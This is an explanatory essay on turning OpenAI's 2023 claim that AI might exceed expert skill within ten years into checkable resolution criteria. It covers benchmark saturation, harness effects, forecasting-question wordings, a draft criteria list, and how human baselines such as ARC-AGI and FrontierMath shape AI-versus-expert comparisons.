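# How to test a ten-year forecast on AI capability: benchmark criteria, expert medians and how they fail

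## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A forecast on AI capability is a claim that AI systems will be able to do a specified thing by a specified date. Companies, survey researchers and prediction platforms publish many of these forecasts, often worded so loosely that two honest readers could look at the same AI systems on that date and disagree about whether the forecast came true. Testing such a forecast means defining its terms precisely, measuring AI systems against people, and checking what experts expect in the years that remain.

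OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI systems would "exceed expert skill level in most domains" and do as much productive work as one of the biggest companies of the day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published the post on 22 May 2023 with two fellow executives, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. This forecast, called the 2023 claim below, has a deadline of 22 May 2033. By October 2026, about a third of the ten years had passed.

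The post was a policy argument that governments and companies should prepare for superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the breadth of human ability). It proposed an international inspectorate modeled on the nuclear one. The sentence about ten years was included to explain the urgency, but journalists read it as a forecast. CBS News' *AI could be smarter than "experts" in 10 years, OpenAI CEO says* called it Altman's "prediction".

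### What the wording leaves open

The first problem is the word "conceivable". Sherman Kent's 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* describes a similar problem in the language of CIA estimates. In 1951, Kent and his colleagues agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he later asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 percent. Kent proposed keeping "possible" for events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds the writer cannot estimate, and he listed "conceivable" as a synonym. He thought the word, used this way, could still prompt a reader to make contingency plans, which is close to how Altman and his co-authors used "conceivable".

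Most readers have never heard of Kent's rule, and Kent admitted that in ordinary speech "possible" often means a low chance, under 40 or 30 or 20 percent. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark gave 240 intelligence analysts 41 expressions and asked what odds each conveyed. For "probably", 90 percent of the analysts gave a figure within ten points of the most common answer, but for "possibly" only 53 percent did. The list did not include "conceivable", but there is little reason to think analysts would have agreed on it more. Kucharski found similar disagreement more recently in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, where over 5,000 quiz participants split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" is likelier.

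So no outcome in 2033 can show that the three authors were wrong. Even if AI systems still trail experts in every field, it will remain true that in 2023 it was conceivable that they would overtake them. A test can settle whether the event they described took place, but not how well they forecast it, because they gave no probability.

The event also needs a sharper definition, because "most domains" comes without a list and the choice of list can decide the answer. Suppose the list has ten fields and AI beats experts in five, including programming. Five of ten is not most. If programming is split into web development, security and data engineering, and AI is ahead in all three, the count becomes seven of twelve, which is most, even though no AI system has improved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language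 models largely drafted and researchers checked, finds the same weakness in the phrase "most economically valuable work" from OpenAI's charter, because it leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means.

"Expert skill level" doesn't specify which experts to compare a system with. It might mean the typical working lawyer or the best one in the country. The definitions of AGI that Sarma and colleagues collect differ in the same way. One compares machines with a typical human in most professions, while another requires them to match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system could meet the lower standard years before the higher one.

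The second half of the claim, about matching the productive activity of a large corporation, concerns economic output. Output depends on more than ability, including whether firms buy the systems, whether regulators allow their use, and how long it takes to rearrange work around them. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate three dates: when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably affects the economy. They cite research on American factories, where the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. They also point out that software spreads much faster than wiring, so the gap may be shorter for AI, but there would still be one, and examination scores cannot measure it.

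### The part that can be checked

The narrower claim left after these cuts is that by 22 May 2033, AI systems will outperform expert humans on cognitive tests taken on a screen. People can observe whether this happens, but the claim still needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true, to specify the fields and the group of experts.

The narrow claim leaves out physical work, and with it much of what surgeons, nurses, electricians and laboratory scientists do. It also leaves out adoption and economic effect, so it could come true in a year when hardly any employer had changed how it works. A pass on the narrow claim would therefore not establish the broad one. A clear failure would be more informative, because AI systems face the fewest obstacles in screen work, and systems that could not beat experts there would be unlikely to beat them in most domains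 taken together.

### Benchmarks, baselines, harnesses and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems with each other or with humans. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, the tasks are small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on whether the player finishes and in how many actions.

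A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by the benchmark's creator, ARC Prize, on a model released in September 2026, also gives an example. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions for each level among the players who completed it. Because this leaves out people who never finished the level, the baseline is somewhat harder to beat than the performance of everyone who played. In the more favourable of two test set-ups, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96 percent of levels.

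That result is about ordinary people, but the 2023 claim is about experts. Which group belongs in a baseline depends on the question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is sensible for mapping the whole range of human ability but sets too low a bar for this claim. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) includes a closer comparison. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, experts in the relevant field averaged about 70 percent, and the leading models of the time scored 85 to 88 percent. Readers still need to know who the experts were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how much time they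 had.

The harness is the software around a model during a test: its tools, memory, retries and budget. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that testing an AI agent means testing the model and the harness together. Retries alone can change the result. If a system succeeds on 75 percent of attempts at a task and gets three independent tries, its developer could truthfully publish either the chance that all three succeed, about 42 percent, or the chance that at least one does, about 98 percent.

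Memory mattered more for Astra. Its best score was 62.7 percent under ARC Prize's standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. Its best score rose to 99.9 percent under a second harness, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. With the reasoning setting switched to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent under the second harness. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made a similar point about an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

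According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW, then carelessly compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Sol had earned its score under the standard harness. Under the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still far above Sol's score. It is fair to use Astra's higher score to test the 2023 claim, because the claim concerns "AI systems" and a system includes its software, but the human experts should then have their usual tools as well.

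A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so a later model can improve on that by two points at most. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap, which gives a ratio R. Its saturation index, exp(−R²), approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its uncertainty. When calculating the uncertainty, the paper replaces the number of questions with its square root so that very large benchmarks do not dominate.

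On a test of 400 questions, for example, the index is about 0.93, well within the saturated range, if the best system scores 95 percent and the fifth-best scores 93 percent. If the fifth-best scored 75 percent, the index would be about 0.03. The index measures only how close the top scores are to each other, so it can also be high when all the leading systems are stuck at a poor score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation.

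Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had a saturation index of 0.7 or more. When the team changed how strongly they discounted the number of questions, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but only about a fifth of them stayed in the same band of the index. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but the claim that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated is only a rough one.

Saturation and human parity are also separate events. Systems may pass the experts while still scoring well below the ceiling, as on GPQA Diamond. A saturated benchmark can still show whether AI beats experts if the experts scored well below the ceiling, but it can no longer show how far ahead the newest system is.

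### Scores and expectations

A probability forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a set date, such as a 60 percent chance that the narrow claim comes true by 22 May 2033. One outcome cannot refute that forecast, since events with a 60 percent chance fail to happen four times in ten. A proper scoring rule can grade a record of many forecasts in a way that rewards people for reporting what they believe. Calling an outcome "conceivable" cannot be scored this way because it gives no probability.

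A median is the middle answer when a group's answers are put in order. If five experts expect the claim to come true in 2029, 2031, 2036, 2050 and 2090, the median is 2036. If the last expert changes 2090 to 2300, the average rises by 42 years but the median stays the same. Survey researchers like the median for this stability, but it also means that a median can hide wide disagreement.

An expert median and a benchmark score are different kinds of evidence, though people often treat them as the same. Astra's 62.7 percent is a record of what one system did on particular tasks in a particular harness, regardless of what experts had thought possible. A median is a record of what people expect. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 as the median date for an even chance of machines that outperform people at every task, where a survey a year earlier had produced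 2060. The thirteen-year difference measures a change in researchers' expectations, which they may have had excellent reasons for, but not a change in what machines could do.

Scores and medians can also fail independently. A score misleads when the test does not measure the ability it is named for, which psychologists call a failure of construct validity. ARC Prize said explicitly that it was not claiming Astra is AGI, because the games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world mostly lacks. A median misleads when the experts are mistaken, or when they answered a different question from the one a reader has in mind. The 2023 claim is itself an expectation, held by three people with a large stake in the outcome. Only measurements can decide its narrow version in May 2033. Until then, expert forecasts can help estimate its chances, and scores can help check whether those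 forecasts are keeping up with progress.

A tester first writes the claim as criteria, with a list of fields, a group of experts and a threshold. Those experts and the AI systems then do the same tasks under fair conditions. The tester measures coding first, then analysis and professional reasoning, and combines the scores into one verdict. Next, the tester reads the expert medians for the remaining years and compares earlier medians with the results. Finally, the tester assigns a probability to the claim and scores that probability against intermediate milestones before the deadline.

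## Writing the claim as criteria that can be checked

The narrow claim about tests on a screen is still too vague for a stranger to judge on 22 May 2033. Anyone turning it into a forecasting question has to decide which systems count, which tasks they do, whom they must beat and by how much, what they may spend, when the deadline is, who rules on disputes, and what happens if a test disappears or turns out to contain errors. Anything left out will have to be decided in 2033 by someone who can already see the results.

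Seemingly minor details of the criteria can change the outcome. Suppose twenty laboratories each enter a system that is slightly worse than the experts but has a 5 percent chance of beating them on a particular test by luck. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one system wins is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. A rule that counts the best result from any system therefore makes a false yes likely, unless developers have to nominate their systems before the test. The required margin also matters, because a small lead can be due to luck. On a test of 400 tasks where both sides score about 80 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap extends roughly 5.5 points in each direction, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that the system is better.

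The criteria also have to name the step that must come before the deadline of 22 May 2033. A laboratory might finish a system that April, release it in July and let outsiders test it in October.

### Five existing wordings

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, hosts two of the best-known attempts to define general AI. The easier one is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). It once had a grander title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and that version requires one "unified" system to pass four tests:

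- hold a conversation well enough to win the silver prize in the Loebner contest, where judges tried to tell chatbots from people;
- score 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense reveals what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

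The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened seven months later. Its early text is preserved in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a play-money prediction market. The system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it, and assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must average 90 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, with at least 75 percent in every subject. It must also solve 90 percent of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, on its first attempt at each.

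By February 2026, the question required only the average score and no longer a minimum of 75 percent in each subject, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. A system that scored 40 percent in five subjects and 95 percent in the other 52 would average just over 90 percent, which passes the new version but fails the old one. There is a reasonable argument for dropping the minimum, because a few wrong answers in the official key could keep any system from reaching 75 percent in one subject without cheating. But forecasts made before and after the edit are about slightly different events.

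LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is a repeated survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for the panel as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must cost at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

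AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked respondents to forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told them to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test data. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10 points of a 100-point "AGI Score", and a score of 100 means that a system matches a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored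 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

| Choice | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | LEAP's AGI | HLMI | AGI Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | One unified system | One unified system | One commercial system | Any unaided machines | One system |
| Tasks | Conversation, pronouns, SAT mathematics, one Atari game | Conversation, model assembly, MMLU, programming | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Every task | Tests of ten abilities |
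| People | College-educated adults; SAT candidates | "At least some humans" | 90th-percentile professionals at their 2025 level | Human workers | Well-educated adults |
| Margin | Fixed pass marks | Fixed pass marks | Any lead | Any lead | Full marks |
| Cost and time | Under 100 hours of game play; no cost limit | Two-hour conversation; no cost limit | Up to 5 times the cost of human labour | Cheaper than human workers | Speed is one of the abilities; no cost limit |
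| Last date | 1 January 2200 | 24 December 2199 | Before 2100 | None | None |
| Judge | A demonstration or the developers; three people in a dispute | A demonstration, the developers or a committee of three | More than half of LEAP panelists | Nobody | Anyone who runs the tests |
| Lost or faulty tests | A comparable pronoun test also counts | Similar conversations and assemblies also count | No rule | No rule | Testers may add newer tests |

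### How each could give the wrong answer

A developer could train one network on SAT problems, pronoun puzzles and a single Atari game, give it a persuasive chat style, and meet the criteria of the weakly general question with a system that does little else. The requirement that the system be "unified" does little to prevent this, because the system only has to do things like explain its SAT reasoning and describe its progress in the game.

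The same question could also stay open long after systems have become very capable. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a post by Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, in which he counts three of the four tests as passed, all but the Atari game. His tally is informal, and it credits the passes to three different models (GPT-4.5 for conversation, GPT-3 for pronouns and GPT-4 for the SAT), while the question requires one system to pass all four. Few laboratories have a commercial reason to test their best model on a 1980s video game. The SAT test also requires that the system have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. A model trained on much of the web probably exceeds that limit, and outsiders can't check.

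The harder Metaculus question includes a robotics task, so a system that surpassed every lawyer, programmer and physicist would still fail if it couldn't assemble a model car. To pass the conversation test, a system has to seem human, but developers often train their systems to admit that they are AI, and a system that knows far more than any person would have to hide this. The question could also resolve yes without anyone running the tests, because it accepts a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could pass.

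LEAP's wording comes much closer to the 2023 claim, and fixing human performance at its 2025 level is sensible because professionals who work with AI will probably improve. But "every" is a strict requirement, and the answer is no if the system falls short in just one occupation. It is also no if running the system costs six times human pay. A false yes is possible too, because the system may fail a tenth of the tasks, and those could be the ones that make the job difficult. The Forecasting Research Institute also states the definition inconsistently. A footnote in the same post summarises it as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which is a harder standard than the 90th percentile.

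HLMI is harder still to satisfy. Read literally, the definition would not be met if machines did a single plumbing job badly, however well they did desk work. Because the definition refers to "machines", a million narrow devices, each good at one task, would meet it without any generally capable system. Nobody could verify "every task" anyway. AI Impacts wrote the definition to collect opinions, and it works much less well for settling a bet.

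Respondents may not have read the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as written. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that other respondents forecast "full automation of labor" (FAOL), when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two events should nearly coincide, yet the aggregate forecast for FAOL was almost seventy years later. The researchers don't know why. They suggest that people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations", or thought about adoption despite being told not to. The FAOL group had also just answered questions about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. A question writer should therefore try a draft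 on a few readers and ask them what they think it means.

The AGI Score doesn't measure expertise, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out specialised, economically valuable knowledge. A system could earn all 100 points and still be worse at tax law than a tax lawyer. A system that beat experts in many fields could also score no higher than 90 if it couldn't store long-term memories. GPT-5 scored zero for that ability, despite full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing.

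Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* already uses the score as a betting criterion. It requires more than 95 points, so a system must earn over half the marks for every ability. The paper's authors or a credible third party must announce the score within six months of the model's release, so a model that deserved a yes could get a no because its evaluation was late. The market's description also gives GPT-5 a score of 58, not 57, and a one-point discrepancy could change the result near the threshold.

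### Measurement or a vote

A question that resolves by measurement is settled by comparing a recorded score with a threshold, and anyone with the data can repeat the check. A question can also resolve by the vote of a named group. Votes have advantages over a long period because panelists can consider work that no test covers and can carry on if a benchmark disappears. LEAP could hardly have used its definition without a vote, since no one is going to measure the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation.

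The drawback is that a forecast of a vote is partly a forecast about the voters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AGI will exist by some date, and expects the panel to say yes with 90 percent probability if it does and 20 percent if it doesn't. Her forecast for the vote should be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41 percent. A reader who took that number as her belief about AGI would be off by eleven points. The same caution applies to LEAP's published figures, because panelists estimate the chance that most LEAP panelists will agree AGI exists.

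A panel that judges whether a forecast came true can have just one member. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament that asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The question ran to 2100, when he would be about 127. Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments) put the chance that he would affirm this by 2050 at about 21 percent. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only 13 percent to AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or have a comparable economic effect. More people answered the later survey and the definition was different, so Bostrom's role can't account for the whole gap. Still, forecasters clearly didn't treat the two criteria as equivalent.

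For the 2023 claim, it is better to let scores decide the outcome and have people judge only whether the scores are valid. Many entries in *Long list of AI questions* rely on a "resolution council" to interpret vague terms. Council members have to be willing to do this work, and every vague term adds to it, so the written rules should leave them as little as possible.

### How often questions break

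Forecasting sites annul a question, or void it without an outcome, when nobody can fairly settle it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the historical annulment rate at Metaculus at about 8 percent. They compared this rate with that of their own system, in which AI agents write questions and later resolve them. An expert who checked 100 of the system's questions found three that needed annulling, one because a US government shutdown had interrupted its data source and two because their sources had never published the required figures.

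From this sample the team estimated an annulment rate of 3.9 percent for its own questions, with an interval from 1.1 to 8.4 percent. That interval includes the Metaculus rate, so the system's claimed advantage is uncertain. The authors also work for the company that built the system.

Questions can also be resolved wrongly. In the same sample, the automated judge gave the wrong answer to two questions and failed to annul two others, for an estimated error rate of 4.9 percent. This is not an error rate for human judges at Metaculus, but it is relevant to 2033 because somebody will be tempted to save money by having AI agents settle the claim. Most of the agents in this system were copies of Gemini 3 Pro, which tended to accept search snippets at face value. On their own, these copies would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions.

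Those questions all resolved within about three months, but the sources for a ten-year question have far more time to fail. If a criterion relies on ten tests, and each has an independent 4 percent chance of becoming unusable, the chance of losing at least one is about a third. The rules therefore have to specify what happens when a test becomes unusable.

### Tests that do not exist yet

A writer in 2023 couldn't just list the best tests of the day, because over ten years the questions and answers could spread through training data (contamination) and the benchmarks could saturate. Many of the harder kinds of professional work, such as projects that take weeks, had no good test. Tests can also be discontinued. The weakly general question referred to the Loebner Prize when it opened in January 2020, but that contest has not taken place since 2019.

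Hendrycks and colleagues keep their definition current by specifying abilities and letting testers supplement the tasks with the best evaluations available at the time. But a tester who already knows how AI systems score on those evaluations can pick the ones that give a preferred result. The forecast's criteria should instead include a rule, fixed now, for choosing evaluations later without regard to how well AI systems have done on them.

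Picking the newest or hardest test can understate a model's ability relative to experts, because benchmark builders often discard questions that current models can answer. For example, a model might answer 80 percent of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and experts 70 percent. If the builder discards the 800 questions that the model got right, the model scores zero on the remaining 200, while experts still score around 70 percent, provided their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The finished benchmark shows experts far ahead, although the model was better on the full set. Choosing an old, saturated test can produce the opposite error.

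A fair rule would set a closing date for the list of candidate tests, admit every test that meets stated standards of size, secrecy and independence, and choose among them by public lottery. If an owner withdraws a chosen test, the next one drawn replaces it. If someone finds faulty questions, the judges delete them and rescore both the AI systems and the people on the rest, so that both are compared on the same test.

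### Why adding criteria lowers the odds

Each added criterion makes success more convincing but less likely, and how much less likely depends on whether the criteria tend to be met together. Suppose a claim has five criteria and a forecaster gives each an 80 percent chance. If the criteria are independent, the chance of meeting all five is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. If they are always met or missed together, it is 80 percent.

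AI capabilities share causes such as computing power, funding and research ideas, so the truth is probably somewhere between. Suppose progress has a 75 percent chance of staying fast, which would give each criterion a 95 percent chance of being met, and a 25 percent chance of stalling, which would give each a 35 percent chance. Each criterion still has an 80 percent chance overall (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80). The chance of meeting all five is 0.75 × 0.95^5 + 0.25 × 0.35^5, or about 58 percent.

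Forecasting the parts separately doesn't remove the problem. Metaculus' *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020) covers the multiple-choice component on its own, but even a perfect forecast for every component would not show how the components are correlated, so forecasters have to estimate the joint event directly. The question writer can help by requiring most of the criteria instead of all of them. If five independent criteria each have an 80 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting at least four is 74 percent.

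### A draft for the 2023 claim

The draft below takes its fields from the US Standard Occupational Classification, which government statisticians designed for other purposes. The classification has ten professional groups and includes all of programming in one of them, so nobody can create a majority of fields by splitting programming into several.

1. The narrow claim comes true if AI systems beat experts in at least six of these ten fields: management; business and finance; computing and mathematics; architecture and engineering; the sciences; community and social service; law; education and libraries; arts and media; healthcare. Only tasks that a person can complete on a screen count.
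2. The experts have at least five years' experience in the occupation that the task comes from. They use their normal tools, except AI systems. The score to beat is that of the median expert.
3. Different AI systems may win different fields. Before testing starts, developers nominate up to three systems per field. If they nominate none, the judges choose from those on public sale. An unreleased system may enter if outside testers run it.
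4. A system may use any software but no human help. It has the same working time as the experts and submits one answer per task. Testers publish its cost, which doesn't affect the verdict.
5. A system wins a field if it scores higher than the median expert and the 98.3 percent confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. (The interval is wider than usual because three systems may try.)
6. The list of candidate tests closes on 22 May 2032. A test qualifies if it has at least 400 unpublished tasks from at least three occupations in the field, if its builders did not select tasks by whether AI could do them, and if no developer of a competing system paid for it or has seen the tasks.
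7. A public lottery ranks the qualifying tests in each field, and the first one applies. If none qualifies, the judges commission one by 22 November 2032.
8. If a test proves faulty, the judges delete the bad tasks and rescore both sides. If fewer than 300 tasks remain, or the owner withdraws the test, the next in the ranking replaces it.
9. Each system must exist in its final form by 22 May 2033. Testers have until 22 November 2033 to finish.
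10. Five judges without a financial interest in any AI developer decide whether tests qualify, whether tasks are faulty and whether anyone broke the rules. They give written reasons, and they cannot overrule a valid score.
11. A field without a valid result is undecided. The verdict is yes if AI systems win six fields and no if they fail to win five. Otherwise the judges annul the question.

The draft does not count cost because the 2023 claim is about skill. It allows different systems to succeed in different fields because OpenAI's sentence refers to "AI systems", so a pass would not show that any single system was general. AI could also pass while losing in law, healthcare, education and management, and many people would hesitate to call that superiority in "most domains".

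It could also miss a real achievement. On a 400-task test where systems and experts both score near 80 percent, clause 5 requires a lead of about seven points, so the answer would be no even if systems were slightly better than experts in every field. Clause 7 is the most fragile. Recruiting experienced professionals for several hundred unpublished tasks in each field is expensive, and if nobody pays for it, annulment is the most likely result.

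## Making the comparison between AI and human experts fair

The draft criteria require AI systems to beat the median expert, but they don't explain how to measure that expert's performance, and the choice of method can favour either side. Almost any system would look superhuman compared with tired volunteers who had ten minutes and no software, but the same system might look very weak compared with the best answer from a large crowd.

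### Average person, typical expert, best expert or pool

ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles released in March 2025, shows how much a comparison between AI and humans depends on which humans are chosen. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that the average test-taker scored 60 percent. It also reported a score of 100 percent for a "human panel", because each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. A leading AI system reached 84.6 percent in February 2026, far above the average test-taker's score and clearly below the panel's.

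The panel's score is a poor measure of any individual's ability. ARC Prize had about nine or ten people try each puzzle. If ten people each have an independent 60 percent chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two succeed is 99.8 percent, so a panel can score almost 100 percent even if each member would solve only about 60 percent of the puzzles alone. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARC-AGI-2* that they dropped puzzles that fewer than two people had solved, so the panel was certain to have a perfect score on the puzzles that remained.

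A pooled score also assumes that someone knows which of the ten answers is right, but ten lawyers who disagree about a contract have nobody to tell them. If a tester uses a pooled score anyway, the AI system should get as many attempts as the group had, with the same credit for a single success.

Even the average depends on how researchers calculate it. Chollet and colleagues recorded 13,405 attempts by 407 people, and 62 percent succeeded, but many of those attempts were at puzzles they later dropped. For the puzzles they kept, they report a success rate of 66 percent across all attempts, or 75 percent when they aggregate by puzzle. They counted any view longer than five seconds as an attempt, so glancing at a puzzle and moving on could count as a failure. A system that scored 70 percent would beat the launch figure and the 62 and 66 percent averages, but not the 75 percent average.

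None of these people were experts, and it's not clear who would count as an expert on these puzzles. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between scores and occupation, programming skill or mathematical background. That suits a test of general reasoning, but testing the 2023 claim requires tasks where expertise helps.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest that comes closer to a fair comparison. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and runs the FrontierMath benchmark, brought about forty exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject specialists to MIT and divided them into eight teams. The average team solved 19 percent of the 23 problems, and the best team solved about 26 percent. The teams' combined score, which counts every problem that at least one team solved, was 35 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22 percent,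 which was above the average team but below the best team and the combined score.

Epoch AI estimates that humans score roughly 20 to 30 percent on these problems. No team had specialists in all four advanced subjects, which lowered the average score, but pooling the teams' answers gave people up to eight attempts at a problem that the model tried once.

### Sample size, pay, time and tools

Some well-known human baselines come from very few people. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people tested the private puzzles in the first ARC benchmark and scored 97 and 98 percent. Their scores show that the puzzles are solvable, but two people are too few to show how the public would do. ARC Prize later estimated that the average person scores 64.2 percent on the benchmark's public puzzles, which are generally easier than the private ones. Counting a puzzle as solved if anyone in a group solves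 it also hides how the average person does. *H-ARC* (2024) found that 98.8 percent of the public puzzles had at least one solver among about ten online participants.

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, has a much larger human study, but the samples for individual games are still small. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 members of the public, who played at a testing centre in San Francisco. At least two people finished each game that ARC Prize kept. Across the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 plays, or 42 percent. Two of the twelve people who played the game sp80 completed it. Since only people who completed a level count towards its baseline, the baseline for the last level of sp80 comes from at most two people.

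A player has to do much better than the average participant to score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. For each completed level, the scoring rule divides the human baseline number of actions by the player's number and squares the result, so a player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent for that level. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games. Astra scored 62.7 percent under the standard harness on the private games, which are harder.

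Human participants should be paid for doing well on what the test measures. ARC Prize paid participants about $130 per session plus $5 for each game they finished. The score depends on the number of actions, but there was no bonus for using fewer, so participants had little reason to save moves. OpenAI points out that models aren't told how they will be scored either, but a developer who knows the scoring rule can train a model for it.

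Time limits vary between studies of the same games. *VISTA* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's participants had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and a hard limit of 30. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) allowed 60 minutes, admitted only people who had beaten a practice game within ten minutes, and analysed only completed games. A baseline from the second study would describe people who were already good at such games and had twice as long to play.

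The FrontierMath teams had 4.5 hours, or less than one person-hour per problem. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. The contest probably understates what mathematicians could do at their normal pace.

| Condition | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | FrontierMath contest |
|---|---|---|---|
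| People | 407 members of the public | 458 members of the public | About 40 strong mathematicians in eight teams |
| Time | 90-minute sessions | At most 30 minutes per game | 4.5 hours for 23 problems |
| Pay | $115–150, plus $5 per solved puzzle | About $130, plus $5 per finished game | $150, or team prizes of $400 to $1,000 |
| Tools | Simple puzzle interface | No scratch pad or code | Internet and code, but no generative AI |
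| Individual or team result | 60% on average | 42% of plays finished (public games) | 19% on average |
| Pooled result | 100% (at least two people) | 100% (at least two people) | 35% (at least one team) |

A human baseline can leave out failed attempts. *Think Fast* (2026) used human working times to estimate how long a task AI models can do without writing out their reasoning. People recruited through professional networks succeeded in 495 of 733 attempts, and the paper used only the times from those successes. If people who would have needed longer tended to fail or give up, those times understate how long the typical person would take.

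*STREAM (ChemBio)* would expose many of these differences, because it asks developers to report the important ones between the human and AI tests. It also asks them to justify the human figure if it is neither an average nor the same measure used for the model. For example, a developer who compared a model's average score with the pooled score of a group of people would have to explain why.

The draft for the 2023 claim has a related gap because it takes the median expert as the standard, and no lawyer is going to complete 400 tasks for a study. Testers would have to give each expert a random subset of the tasks, with enough overlap between subsets to distinguish a weak expert from one who got difficult tasks, and estimate the median from those results.

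### Putting people and models on one scale

Researchers have tried to place people and AI systems on a common scale so that this work doesn't have to be repeated for every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) supplied the method for models, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))). A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent, and with a slope of 1, a model one point higher should score about 73 percent. Because some models are tested on more than one benchmark, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

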